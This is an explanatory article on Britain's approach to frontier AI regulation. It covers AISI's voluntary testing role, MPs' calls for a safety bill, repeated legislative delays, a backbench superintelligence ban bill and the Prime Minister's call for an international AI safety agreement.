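Britain has paid for the science without passing a law. Its AISI has become one of the world's leading testers of AI models, and other countries have copied it. This is good evidence that government funding can produce some tools without legal pressure. The United States gives its equivalent body about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press.

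Other tools have not followed. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that AISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee access to a model before release. Sunak had said that companies should not mark their own homework. Three years later, the committee heard that developers still set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

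In late November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter. The directors were highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance. But if they are right about the techniques, three years of well-funded research did not produce the mature science Sunak was waiting for.

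The later delay was mainly due to politics and concerns about investment, not science. Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" on the companies developing the most powerful models. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026), a draft bill was supposed to be ready by the end of that year. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian news report, says the government had planned a short bill requiring companies to submit their models to AISI for testing, but put it off to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment, and promised a broader bill later. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blames the delay on competing priorities.

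As of early December 2026, the UK government had not introduced a bill on frontier AI. In October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers (both quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The committee of MPs wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a regulator that could pause dangerous training.

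The only UK bill on the most powerful AI systems comes from a backbench MP, Alex Sobel, and would ban superintelligence. Its definition of superintelligence, given in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security by overriding or sidelining human authorities. Nobody has a test that shows in advance whether a system could do this. The bill has no government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes it as unlikely to progress.

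On 30 November, Burnham called for an international agreement on AI safety, to be signed at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. He asked companies to be open about risks and offered them AISI's help with testing, but announced no law requiring either (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). According to Inc. Russia (2026), AISI planned to publish draft standards within weeks, and these would also be voluntary.
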